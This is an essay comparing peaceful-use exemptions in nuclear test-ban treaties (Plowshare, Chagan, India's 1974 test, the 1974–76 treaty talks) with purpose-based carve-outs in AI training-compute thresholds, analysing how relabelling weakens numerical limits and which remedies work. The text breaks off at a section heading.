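# Peaceful-use exemptions as ways around nuclear and AI compute limits

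## How an exempt purpose can weaken a numerical limit

A peaceful-use exemption leaves an activity outside a legal limit because its purpose is civilian. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), agreeing not to hold underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons. The treaty set no yield limit on explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation or gas extraction. Civilian explosions need the same kind of device as weapons tests, and a White House release of May 1976, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, acknowledged that there was "no essential distinction" between the two technologies. Under the 1974 terms alone, either side could have set off a 300-kiloton device, called it an engineering project, and learned much of what a forbidden weapons test would have taught it. A companion treaty closed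 this gap in 1976 by applying the same limit to civilian explosions.

Governments have since written numerical thresholds into AI law, based on the computation that goes into a model. Some of these rules, and several proposals for stricter ones, contain a carve-out (a category of activity exempt from the limit) or a separate threshold (a different number for one category). Either can encourage relabelling, which means presenting an activity as part of a less restricted category while keeping most of what the limit was meant to deny.

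### Yield, training compute and dual use

Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, measured as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. A limit of 150 kilotons corresponds to 150,000 tons of TNT.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train an AI model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers by running data through it. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, warns against confusing it with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. FLOP is to FLOP/s as distance is to speed. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, a figure that appears in several AI rules. Heim writes that regulators like the measure because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities,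 a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider could in principle check it without seeing the model's design.

Someone still has to decide which operations count toward a compute limit. California's law counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A recital of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, counts the computation behind all methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, including the generation of synthetic training data. The word "intended" makes the count depend on purpose, so a developer that had generated the data for some other declared reason might argue for leaving those operations out.

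Apart from such complications, neither number indicates purpose. A 100-kiloton explosion could dig a reservoir or test a warhead, and a training run of 10^26 operations could produce a model for any purpose.

Such technologies are dual use, meaning they serve both civilian and military ends, or both harmless and dangerous ones. Most technology is dual use to some degree, so for a limit it matters more whether an outsider can tell the uses apart. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise, with a fermenter that may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places the big computing clusters used for AI somewhere in between. The buildings are hard to miss because they draw a great deal of power and need cooling and thousands of advanced chips, but one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products,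 intelligence analysis and military programmes.

### What happens above the line

A threshold can forbid whatever exceeds it, as the TTBT did. It can also require a licence or merely impose duties such as reporting.

Most AI compute thresholds in law impose duties on developers without capping compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The provider may still train and sell it, but must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against intruders under Article 55, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and also doesn't limit the size of a training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each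 new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the largest must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). This fits Heim's view that compute thresholds are good for triggering closer scrutiny of a model.

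*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" federal licensing system for AI models whose framework the Trump administration has not published, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) surveys stronger bills before Congress. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or development inputs. Compute is one such input, so CAISI could use that power to cap it if the draft became law.

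Relabelling is more tempting under a cap than under a reporting duty, because it can get a developer a model it was not supposed to have. A developer that avoids a reporting duty saves some paperwork and keeps officials from looking closely, but it could lawfully have trained the model anyway. The test-ban treaties were caps, so they are more relevant to the caps that people now propose for AI than to most AI law now in force.

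### When relabelling pays

An exemption does not always lead to abuse. Relabelling pays when four conditions hold together:

1. The same act serves both purposes. One explosion can loosen rock and also show a designer how a device performs.
2. The actor chooses the label. If a government's own announcement makes an explosion "peaceful", the label costs nothing.
3. The inspector cannot observe the purpose. Instruments can estimate a yield, but what the engineers hoped to learn leaves no trace in the ground.
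4. The benefit survives the change of label. If the exempt version has to be so small, or so altered, that it no longer delivers what the limit was meant to deny, there is little point in claiming the exemption.

A peaceful-use exemption can defeat a numerical limit even when the declared purpose is true. An explosion can dig a canal and also be useful to a weapons laboratory. Penalties for false statements do not cover this case, because the civilian label is accurate.

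Relabelling is hard to measure because the people who do it have no reason to disclose it. One of the better measurements comes from tax policy. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a programme that cut a firm's income tax if its reported spending on research and development exceeded a set share of revenue. Before 2008 the share was 5 percent, and a firm that reached it could pay tax at 15 percent instead of the ordinary 33 percent. The programme rewarded firms for exceeding a threshold, whereas an arms limit rewards staying below one, but the conditions are otherwise similar. Chinese accounting rules list research as a subcategory of administrative expenses, so a firm could relabel ordinary office costs as research. Firms filled in their own accounts, and auditors had trouble detecting the change.

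Firms bunched just above the thresholds. Their other administrative expenses dropped at the same points, as one would expect if firms had relabelled some of those expenses as research. Using a model of how firms choose between real research and relabelling, Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabelled. The programme also increased real research.

The study shows that relabelling can be large even when accounts are open and audited, but that percentage can't be used to estimate how much relabelling to expect with explosions or training runs. The study also relied on combining the returns of many firms, which revealed a pattern that no single audit would have. Two nuclear powers, or a handful of AI developers, would be too few to produce such a pattern.

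### Lenient and stricter categories

When one category has a lighter rule than another, actors have an incentive to move into it. Two hypothetical cases show the effect in numbers.

Suppose a law caps training runs at 10^26 operations but allows 10^27 for medical models, and lets developers classify their own models. A company that wants a general-purpose model needing 4 × 10^26 operations could devote 5 percent of the run to medical papers and register the model as medical. The run would then be legal because it is well under the medical limit, even though 3.8 × 10^26 operations went into general training, nearly four times the general cap.

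Suppose a different law requires developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, but lowers the threshold to 10^24 for models trained mainly on chemical data, where "mainly" means more than half of the operations. (A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a lower threshold of this kind for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.) A developer plans a run of 5 × 10^24 operations, with 3 × 10^24 spent on chemical data and the rest on ordinary text. The chemical share is 60 percent, so the developer must report the run. If it adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations of ordinary text, the total rises to 6.2 × 10^24 and the chemical share falls to 48 percent. The developer no longer has to report, even though the run is 24 percent larger and includes just as much training on chemical data. It would gain less from this change if the extra text made the model worse at chemistry.

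Regulators seem to have a much harder time policing actors who leave a stricter category than actors who claim a lenient one. They can demand evidence before agreeing to a claim, but an actor leaving a stricter category doesn't have to declare anything. The regulator then has to find a run that nobody has declared as chemical and show that it belongs in that category.

### Concealment and redesign

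Relabelling is easy to confuse with other ways around a limit. The company in the medical example could have concealed the run by training the model in a secret data centre. It could have split the run among subsidiaries and hoped that nobody would add up the total compute. It could also have built a smaller model that stayed under 10^26 operations, which is lawful redesign and more or less what the cap was meant to achieve.

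Daley separates some of these problems in discussing a hypothetical US–Chinese agreement on training runs. A secret cluster is a problem of detection, and a run spread over several firms or countries is a problem of accounting and attribution. Better algorithms let a compliant run produce a more capable model than the threshold was meant to allow. If a developer relabels a run as exempt, the monitor may find the run, count every operation correctly and still apply the wrong rule.

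Exempting some purposes can weaken one of the main arguments for compute thresholds. Heim argues that thresholds are hard to circumvent because a developer who cuts compute to get under the line will generally end up with a weaker and less risky model. This is persuasive for a given state of algorithms, but it assumes the developer has to change the model. If the rule has categories to choose from, a developer can reclassify the model and keep all of the compute, so the argument no longer applies.

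The Chinese tax records show the same difference between faking and relabelling. Firms could not easily invent research expenses, because the tax authority held invoices from their business partners. Those invoices were little help against relabelling, because the expenses were real but recorded under the wrong heading.

Exemptions by purpose also make inspection more intrusive. Daley expects a monitor checking a training run against a threshold to ask about chip inventories, the connections between chips, their utilisation, network traffic and perhaps the training workload itself. Most of this information helps to measure compute, but only the workload is of much use for determining purpose, and it is probably what a laboratory or a defence ministry would least like to show. Daley's imagined agreement would cover any run above the threshold regardless of purpose, so a monitor would not need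 to determine what the run was for.

### Remedies

Five remedies recur in the nuclear and AI cases, and each attacks a different part of the problem:

- One limit for all purposes (a purpose-neutral limit), the solution of 1976, makes the label worthless, because the number is the same under every label.
- Abolishing the category leaves nothing to relabel as, at the price of whatever honest use the category had.
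- Defining the category by something observable spares the inspector from judging intent, as when the TTBT's protocol counted every explosion at a declared weapons test site as a weapons test.
- Case-by-case approval, which produces an authorised exemption, takes the choice of label away from the actor and gives it to an outside body.
- Supplying the benefit without the technology gives an honest user the canal while somebody else keeps the device, an idea that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 applied to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

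Some of these are weaker than they look. An observable marker helps only if it is hard to change, and a state that can bury a device at a test site can usually bury one elsewhere. Requiring approval works only for lenient categories, because nobody applies to join a stricter one. Even with approval, relabelling can continue. The Chinese firms had to apply for their tax status and undergo a special audit, yet Chen and colleagues still found relabelling on a large scale. They argue, though, that concentrating the audits on fewer firms made relabelling more expensive than it would have been under a tax credit open to everyone.

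## Civilian nuclear explosions before they were limited, 1957–1974

People proposed civilian uses for nuclear explosions well before any treaty limited the military ones. In November 1949, soon after the first Soviet nuclear test, the Soviet delegate Andrei Vishinsky told the United Nations that his country was using atomic energy to blow up mountains and irrigate deserts, not to stockpile bombs. He was defending a weapons programme, and the Soviet Union did not carry out a civilian explosion until 1965, according to Nordyke's *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (1998). Nordyke wrote as an insider, having worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, where much of the American civilian programme began.

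### Plowshare and the Sedan crater

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for American nuclear weapons, approved Project Plowshare in June 1957 and announced it a year later. The project was meant to test whether nuclear explosives could do industrial work cheaply. Some of the proposed explosions would move earth to make harbours, canals and mountain cuttings. Others, much deeper, would crack rock so that gas or oil could flow out.

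The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 nuclear tests with 35 detonations between December 1961 and May 1973. About half of the tests released roughly 5 kilotons or less, and the largest single detonation was 105 kilotons. In November 1960, planners wanted to dig a harbour in Alaska with one explosion of 200 kilotons and four of 20 kilotons. They gave up that plan in 1962 and turned to a sea-level canal across Central America, which was never built.

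Sedan was the largest excavation experiment. On 6 July 1962 the AEC set off a 104-kiloton thermonuclear device 635 feet (194 metres) under the Nevada Test Site. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, it threw out about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater 1,280 feet (390 metres) across and 320 feet (98 metres) deep. The engineers wanted to know how crater size grows with yield up to about 100 kilotons and how much air blast, ground shock and radioactivity to expect, information a canal builder would need.

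Plowshare came closest to commercial use with natural gas. Three explosions between 1967 and 1973 increased the flow from poor gas fields, but they put some radioactive tritium into the gas. By 1974 government and industry had invested about $82 million in the technique, and analysts expected 25 years of production to recover only 15 to 40 percent of that investment.

### The Soviet programme and Chagan

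The Soviet programme, "Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy", dates from the mid-1960s. The Soviet government was campaigning for a complete test ban in the late 1950s, and Nordyke suspects that this is why the programme started late. Alexander Zakharenkov, who ran the programme, was a chief designer at one of the two Soviet weapons laboratories.

Nordyke counts 122 Soviet explosions by 1988, most of them between 2 and 20 kilotons. All ten excavation experiments took place between January 1965 and December 1974. Soviet engineers also used explosions to seal runaway gas wells, hollow out storage caverns in salt and get more oil from failing fields. At the Grachevka field, near the Urals, output rose about 40 percent above earlier projections after three explosions in 1965. The largest scheme was a canal to carry water from the north-flowing Pechora river towards the Volga and the Caspian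 Sea. It called for several hundred nuclear explosives, with up to twenty detonated at once for a combined yield of as much as 3 megatons.

The Soviet programme began with the Chagan test on 15 January 1965, when engineers exploded a 140-kiloton device 178 metres below the dry bed of the Chagan river, on the edge of the Semipalatinsk weapons test site in Kazakhstan. The explosion made a crater 408 metres wide and 100 metres deep, and its raised lip dammed the river. Bulldozers cut a channel through the lip, and the spring melt filled the crater with 6.4 million cubic metres of water, while another 10 million collected behind the lip. Efim Slavsky, the minister responsible for nuclear weapons, was reportedly the first person to swim in the lake. Farmers were still watering cattle there when Nordyke wrote.

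About 20 percent of the radioactive products escaped into the air, and American and Japanese instruments detected them over Japan. The US government took the explosion for a large weapons test that had leaked by accident and asked Moscow to explain. Moscow replied only that the explosion had taken place deep underground and that the leak was insignificant. The explosion's civilian label made no difference, because the Americans could not infer it from the debris and the Soviet government did not mention it.

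### What a civilian explosion could teach a weapons designer

Before Plowshare's first explosion, AEC officials found that civilian devices were too similar to weapons for their designs to be declassified. Because civilian industry would eventually have to use the devices, the commission decided to run the whole programme at the Secret level. *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, a report from the Livermore laboratory, says that any peaceful use of nuclear explosives could advance weapons research.

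Any nuclear explosion shows the designer at least whether the device works and how much energy it releases. Many Plowshare tests were also meant to develop new devices. The U.S. Department of Energy classes 15 of the 27 tests as device-development experiments, all of them at the Nevada Test Site. Nine of these served to develop an excavation explosive that would get nearly all its energy from fusion, which leaves far less long-lived radioactivity than fission does. By the end, Nordyke writes, each such explosive would have released fewer fission products into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion. The programme also produced a 33-kiloton device less than 20 centimetres in diameter, to fit down a gas well. Both designs had a sound civilian purpose, but a laboratory that can ignite a large fusion charge with very little fission, or make a device that powerful and that narrow, has presumably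 learned something useful about weapons too. The AEC announced the planned yields of its civilian tests in advance, except for some of these development tests.

Military interest in Plowshare extended beyond weapons design. The programme's first explosion, Gnome, was a 3-kiloton shot in a bed of salt in New Mexico in December 1961. Researchers wanted to study isotopes, neutrons and the recovery of heat. The Defense Department added a programme for detecting and identifying underground tests, which had 19 projects, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. A cavity in salt can also muffle a later explosion, which made salt a contentious subject in the test-ban talks then under way.

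The Soviet Union's three explosions on the Mangyshlak plateau, between the Caspian and Aral seas, are more suspicious. It set them off in 1969 and 1970, with yields of 31, 84 and 75 kilotons, and said it was studying how the ground sinks to form reservoirs. Nobody seems to have tried to store water in the two resulting craters. Unconfirmed newspaper reports later described the explosions as a search for a place to test megaton weapons. Nordyke finds this consistent with the history of Soviet testing, because the army needed such a site and opened one on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya in 1972. If the reports are right, the explosions provided useful information about the site but hardly any about the device.

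There was also much that weapons designers could not learn from civilian explosions. In a memoir published by the PIR Center, a Russian arms control institute, the former Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev compares a weapons test site to a field laboratory, with instruments for checking a device's actual behaviour against its design. Designers who set off a device at the bottom of a gas well could learn its yield, but much less about why it was higher or lower than they expected. They also could not use a canal project to learn how a warhead or a satellite withstands radiation from a nearby explosion, which both sides studied in special tests. And engineers prefer a device that they already trust. Before the 1971 Taiga explosion, a trial for the Pechora canal that used three 15-kiloton charges, Soviet designers tested the new low-fission design at Semipalatinsk. Most of what they learned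 about the design probably came from that earlier test.

Neither superpower had much reason to disguise a weapons test as a civilian project in these years. From 1963, both could legally test weapons underground at any yield, provided the radioactive debris stayed within their own borders. By Timerbaev's figures, between 1969 and 1973 the United States exploded seven devices above 150 kilotons and the Soviet Union carried out 18 tests above that level. Because there was no yield limit to evade, the record before 1974 is weak evidence of how either side would have behaved under one.

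### The test-ban talks of 1958–1963

A complete ban on weapons tests would have given them that motive, and Soviet officials noticed this early. In September 1958, after an American scientist presented Plowshare's results at a conference in Geneva, the chief Soviet delegate, Vasily Emelyanov, called a press conference and denounced civilian explosions as "a 'cover' to evade suspension of bomb tests". The suspension began on 31 October 1958 and lasted almost three years. The United States did not use Plowshare to get around it. Planners continued with studies and chemical explosives but set off no nuclear device until after the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

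Meanwhile, diplomats in Geneva tried to write an exemption that nobody could abuse. In early 1959 the Soviet delegation proposed that each side be allowed to examine the other's civilian devices inside and out, and that both sides have the same number of explosions. Full inspection would have made it hard to try out a secret design. The Americans disliked the proposal because they thought it would mean handing over their designs, and US law restricted the release of weapons information.

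In 1960 the United States suggested a shared stockpile for the explosions needed in research on detecting tests. Each nuclear power would contribute older devices, and all three could examine them. Research explosions, like civilian ones, could have military benefits, but a designer learns little from firing an old device whose behaviour is already known, so the pool would have removed most of that benefit. The Soviet delegation answered that it planned no research explosions and had no reason to contribute. In 1961 the Kennedy administration offered to let Soviet experts look inside the American devices if Congress agreed, but the conference failed for other reasons. The pool would also have suited Plowshare badly, because the programme needed new, cleaner explosives and later conducted nine tests to develop them.

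The Western powers tried again in August 1962 with a draft treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed civilian explosions in those environments if all the original parties agreed, or if they followed rules in an annex. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, write that the annex was still unfinished a year later, partly because American officials had not decided how much disclosure they would demand from others or accept for themselves.

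Negotiators in Moscow dropped the exception for civilian explosions in July 1963. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, argued that the treaty already allowed underground explosions and that a second gap would make it look weaker to the public. The American negotiator Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that Lord Hailsham, for Britain, pointed out that Gromyko's draft banned only weapons tests and so permitted civilian explosions everywhere. Under that wording, a government could have exploded a device in the open air and called it civilian. The Western draft also allowed civilian explosions, but it gave the other original parties a veto over them.

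The American side then traded away the civilian exception for a clause allowing a party to withdraw. It badly wanted this clause, chiefly because China might soon test a bomb and because the Senate would insist on it. Washington had authorised Harriman to make the trade, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Harriman offered it "with reluctance" three days after the exchange with Gromyko, as the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records. Kennedy approved the concession knowing that the AEC would object.

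The drafters added the phrase "or any other nuclear explosion" to the treaty's ban on nuclear weapon tests. The ban covers explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as underground explosions that send radioactive debris across a border. It applies whatever the purpose of the explosion, but the negotiators hardly discussed the risk that weapon tests would be relabelled as peaceful. Gromyko's stated worry was how an exception for peaceful explosions would look. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, officials in Washington feared that senators might read the phrase as forbidding the use of nuclear weapons in war.

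Harriman got Gromyko to agree on 22 July that any party could later ask for an amendment allowing civilian explosions, and the two men mentioned a new Panama canal and the Soviet plans to reverse a river, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*. Western negotiators also got the threshold for amendments lowered from two-thirds of the parties to a majority, which still had to include the three original parties. The parties never passed such an amendment. The Chagan and Taiga explosions both spread detectable debris beyond Soviet borders, and foreign governments complained both times. Moscow still kept its canal plans, hoping for an understanding with the United States that would make large excavations compatible with the treaty.

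### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: benefits without devices

The 1963 treaty still left any state free to build a device and explode it underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, covers the device itself, whatever its purpose. Article II forbids countries without nuclear weapons to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", which includes devices built for civilian work such as digging a canal. Article I forbids the nuclear powers to transfer such devices, or control over them, to anyone.

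Countries such as Mexico, Brazil and Nigeria feared losing a technology that the two superpowers were advertising as the future of engineering. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty compensated them by promising that nuclear powers would make the "potential benefits" of peaceful explosions available to the other parties without discrimination, under international observation. The price of the explosive was to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. If a country wanted a harbour, technicians from a nuclear power would bring the device, keep custody of it and set it off, so the country would not learn how to make a bomb.

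The explosion service under Article V was well designed to stop governments from relabelling weapons work as civilian, because a government that honestly wanted a civilian explosion would get one without building its own device. If a government refused the service and insisted on its own device, others would have reason to suspect its motives. But the scheme had two weaknesses. It did not stop the nuclear powers from using the civilian label themselves, and it depended on an international agreement for supplying explosions, which governments never concluded. No country received an explosion under Article V.

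India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, told the disarmament conference in 1967 that non-nuclear countries might tolerate inequality in weapons but not "atomic apartheid" in economic development. India held that states should renounce nuclear weapons but not peaceful nuclear explosions, and it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Article 18 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco

Latin American governments had meanwhile tried to keep the civilian exemption and regulate it. Their Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in February 1967, made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Article 18 says parties may carry out explosions for peaceful purposes, including ones that involve "devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons". They must notify the treaty's agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency in advance, describe the device and its expected yield, and let observers watch the preparations and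 the explosion.

But Article 18 also requires them to respect Articles 1 and 5. Article 1 bans nuclear weapons. Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as any device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics "appropriate for use for warlike purposes". Brazil and Argentina declared that Article 18 gave them a right to build and explode their own civilian devices. Mexico, the United States and Britain disagreed. They argued that every device anyone knew how to make was fit for war and therefore a weapon under Article 5, so countries could not use the permission until someone invented an explosive that could serve only civilian purposes.

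Both interpretations have problems. On the Mexican and American view, the drafters permitted devices "similar" to weapons and then banned all of them by definition. On the Brazilian and Argentine view, whether a device is a weapon depends on what its owner intends, which observers could not see. Observers could attend the explosion, but the treaty gave them no power to refuse it, and by then the country would have built its device. This makes the arrangement weaker than an exemption that requires authorisation. Brazil and Argentina kept to their interpretation for over two decades. In a 1991 bilateral agreement, they renounced civilian explosions for as long as civilian devices could not be distinguished from weapons.

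### India's test of May 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a plutonium device about 107 metres under the Rajasthan desert, near Pokhran. The Indian Atomic Energy Commission announced a "peaceful nuclear explosion experiment", said India was interested in using the technology for mining and earth-moving, and repeated India's opposition to military uses. It put the yield at 12 kilotons, though many outside estimates are lower.

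The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay. Canada had supplied the reactor under a 1956 agreement, and the United States had sold India 21 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed to sustain its chain reaction. India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and the American contract contained a similar pledge. Both documents predated the International Atomic Energy Agency, and neither defined "peaceful" or gave outside inspectors the right to track the plutonium.

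Both suppliers had already warned India against such an explosion. In November 1970 the United States told India that it would regard even a civilian explosion with this plutonium as a breach of the contract. Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wrote to Indira Gandhi in October 1971 with much the same warning. Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements in advance for a hypothetical case.

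India's legal argument was stronger than its critics usually admitted. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's ban on explosive devices did not bind it. It had joined the 1963 treaty, which permits underground explosions if the debris stays within the country. Its pledges of "peaceful purposes" did not obviously rule out excavation with explosives, given the ordinary meaning of the phrase in 1956. The United States started a programme for such excavation in 1957, the Soviet Union followed, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. On this view, a supplier could not change a contract by announcing its interpretation fifteen years later. Indian officials added that the American heavy water had leaked away and been replaced with Indian heavy water, although US officials later conceded that some of the original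 had probably still been in the reactor.

Canada and India disagreed about whether "peaceful" described the purpose of an explosion or the kind of device that produced it. Canada argued that a device that could equally be a bomb could not be peaceful, whatever its owner intended. This position makes sense as policy but is less secure as a reading of their 1956 agreement, which did not include that definition.

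India's claim of a civilian purpose has held up less well than its legal argument. Indian scientists presented data on the 1974 explosion at an international meeting on civilian uses in Vienna in 1975, as the Americans and Russians had done with theirs. But no mine or canal followed, and India's next nuclear explosions, in 1998, were openly weapons tests. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who directed the 1974 work, recalled in a memoir that two of Indira Gandhi's advisers had argued against going ahead, and that Gandhi decided for it because India needed the demonstration. In 1997 he told the Press Trust of India that the device had been a bomb and that the test was "not all that peaceful". His account shows that the project's director did not consider "peaceful" a full description of the test, but it can't establish what everyone in the government intended, and Gandhi may well have wanted to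 keep several options open.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's 1974 test and ended it in 1976. The United States reacted more mildly in public, but it obtained a written assurance that India would not use American fuel from the Tarapur power station for any explosive. In December 1974 Canada began to require all its customers to rule out explosive devices explicitly. The main supplier countries started meeting in London the following year. Their guidelines, published in 1978, called for every buyer to promise not to make "any nuclear explosive device", so a new customer could no longer set off a nuclear explosion under a pledge of peaceful use.

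## The treaties of 1974 and 1976: one yield limit for weapons tests and civilian explosions

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the TTBT in Moscow on 3 July 1974, less than seven weeks after India's explosion. Its limit would apply only from 31 March 1976, so both sides had almost 21 months to finish their larger tests. Article III, whose text appears in *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, exempted underground explosions "for peaceful purposes" from the treaty and called for a separate agreement on them "at the earliest possible time".

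Marcum wrote in *Status of PNE Negotiations*, a 1975 National Security Council staff memo, that the separate agreement was necessary because the Soviets had insisted at the summit on civilian explosions larger than 150 kilotons. American officials disagreed about what Nixon had conceded. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and national security adviser, told colleagues in September 1974 that Nixon and Brezhnev had agreed to find out whether inspection could distinguish large civilian explosions from weapons tests. He argued that the United States might conclude this was impossible but could not refuse to look. At a later meeting, recorded in State Department minutes with the same title, Kissinger went further and said Nixon had already accepted larger excavation shots. Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control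 and Disarmament Agency, replied that he thought the two leaders had only agreed to explore the possibilities.

### What Article III allowed

Article III set no yield limit, did not define a peaceful purpose and did not require either side to give the other any information. The treaty's protocol added one restriction: it counted every explosion at a declared weapons test site as a weapons test, so Article III applied only to explosions elsewhere. To use the exclusion for weapons work, a government would have had to explode its device away from the test site, without the familiar geology and permanent instruments there.

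The 1974 text did not stop a government from testing a new weapon design at a canal site, at any yield, or from surrounding the hole with the instruments of a weapons test. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt (1974), in *Verification Panel Meeting on PNEs*, a briefing for Kissinger, also raised the possibility of using an excavation shot to test how well a missile silo withstood a nuclear explosion. The 1963 treaty still applied, but a deep, well-sealed shot would have complied with it.

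This gap was of no use before 31 March 1976, because until then a government could test a large weapon openly at its own test site. The date therefore became the working deadline for a civilian treaty. A few weeks before the deadline, Brent Scowcroft, by then Ford's national security adviser, considered what to do if the talks failed. He wrote in *PNE Verification Panel Meeting* (1976) that the United States could not consider itself bound by the TTBT if the other side was "free to conduct weapons tests in the guise of PNEs" (peaceful nuclear explosions).

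### What each side wanted

Talks on the second treaty opened in Moscow on 7 October 1974. Igor Morokhov, who was enthusiastic about civilian explosions, led the Soviet delegation, and Walter Stoessel, the US ambassador, led the American one.

The Soviet side cared most about the Pechora canal. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Interagency Study Group* (1974) estimated that the project would take about 250 explosions of 40 to 600 kilotons and predicted fallout that instruments could easily detect in Japan and China. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote that digging the canal most efficiently would require yields of up to 400 to 600 kilotons. Under a 150-kiloton limit, engineers would need more explosives to dig the same length of canal, which would cost more and release more radioactivity.

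In the first round the Soviet delegates wanted no limit on the yield or number of civilian explosions, according to the State Department's *TTBT/PNE Negotiations*. They said that few individual explosions would exceed 150 kilotons, but they would not commit to that. For verification, they proposed relying on each side's own seismic stations and satellites, plus whatever information the country carrying out the explosion chose to supply. They also wanted an agreement on scientific cooperation, with exchanges of personnel. These terms would have let each government label its own explosions civilian and decide how much evidence to provide. A briefing paper in the Ford Library suggests that American officials suspected much of this position was Morokhov's own rather than the Soviet leadership's.

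The United States had no civilian explosions planned, so in practice the negotiators were discussing limits on Soviet ones. The United States wanted to ensure that civilian explosions did not provide military benefits that the TTBT denied, that it could verify this, and that the new treaty was consistent with older ones, especially the 1963 treaty.

Officials in Washington disagreed about how strict the rules for civilian explosions should be. According to Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, the AEC hoped a treaty would revive Plowshare and argued that inspectors could tell some large civilian devices from weapons. The Defense Department worried about what Soviet designers would learn and wanted tight rules. Iklé's agency opposed civilian explosions altogether. Some AEC officials also favoured a hard line, but because they hoped it would defeat the TTBT. The British government preferred to ban all civilian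 explosions. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought proposing a ban was useful only as an opening bid, because Article III implied that some civilian explosions would go ahead.

### Why the United States held out for equal limits

The AEC's case for a higher civilian limit rested on the "clean", low-fission explosives designed for excavation, which were larger and heavier than practical weapons of the same yield. If inspectors could confirm that an explosion had involved very little fission, they could be fairly sure that it had not been a test of a new warhead. They would collect rock that the explosion had melted, with radioactive products trapped inside, and analyse it in their own country. American officials worked out a scheme that limited the fission yield to 0.2 kilotons and set a ceiling of up to a megaton on the total yield. They expected inspections to cost about $200,000 for each explosion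 and $5 million to $10 million for the whole canal.

This was a reasonable attempt to define the civilian category by something observable, but it did not work for explosions that stay underground, such as those meant to increase the flow of gas. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt considered it essential to keep these within the weapons limit. They saw a possible long-term military benefit even in excavation, because the explosions would provide data on very clean, high-yield devices. Only the Soviet Union would collect these data unless the United States also began using nuclear explosions for excavation.

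Before the third round of talks in June 1975, Iklé, in *Threshold Test Ban/PNE Negotiations*, compared the scheme with a simpler trade. The Soviet Union would accept 150 kilotons for every individual explosion. In return the United States would drop the fission limit and the rock samples, and would allow groups of explosions with a much higher total. Iklé had several objections to the higher limit:

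- American inspectors would be measuring radioactivity from explosions that the United States probably regarded as violations of the 1963 treaty.
- A treaty that distinguished civilian devices from advanced weapons would help other countries argue that their own devices were civilian.
- If the two sides later lowered the limit on weapons tests, the separate civilian limit would become an increasingly troublesome loophole, and one that only the Soviet Union could use.

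The last objection applies to any separate threshold. Negotiators may accept a small gap between two limits, but the gap can grow if they later tighten only one. The 1976 treaty did not entirely remove this risk, because it sets its own limit of 150 kilotons instead of referring to the weapons limit. If the weapons limit had been lowered, the 1976 treaty would have needed an amendment to match.

Iklé also saw a political advantage in equal limits. The 150-kiloton threshold was well above the smallest yield that American instruments could verify, and officials could explain this partly by the needs of civilian projects. A drawback of a shared limit is that negotiators may set it higher than they would for weapons alone if it has to accommodate a genuine civilian use.

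Congress applied similar pressure. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reported that many members already saw Article III as a serious loophole, and expected trouble in the Senate unless the new agreement banned civilian explosions above 150 kilotons or restricted them severely.

### How the Soviet Union came to accept 150 kilotons

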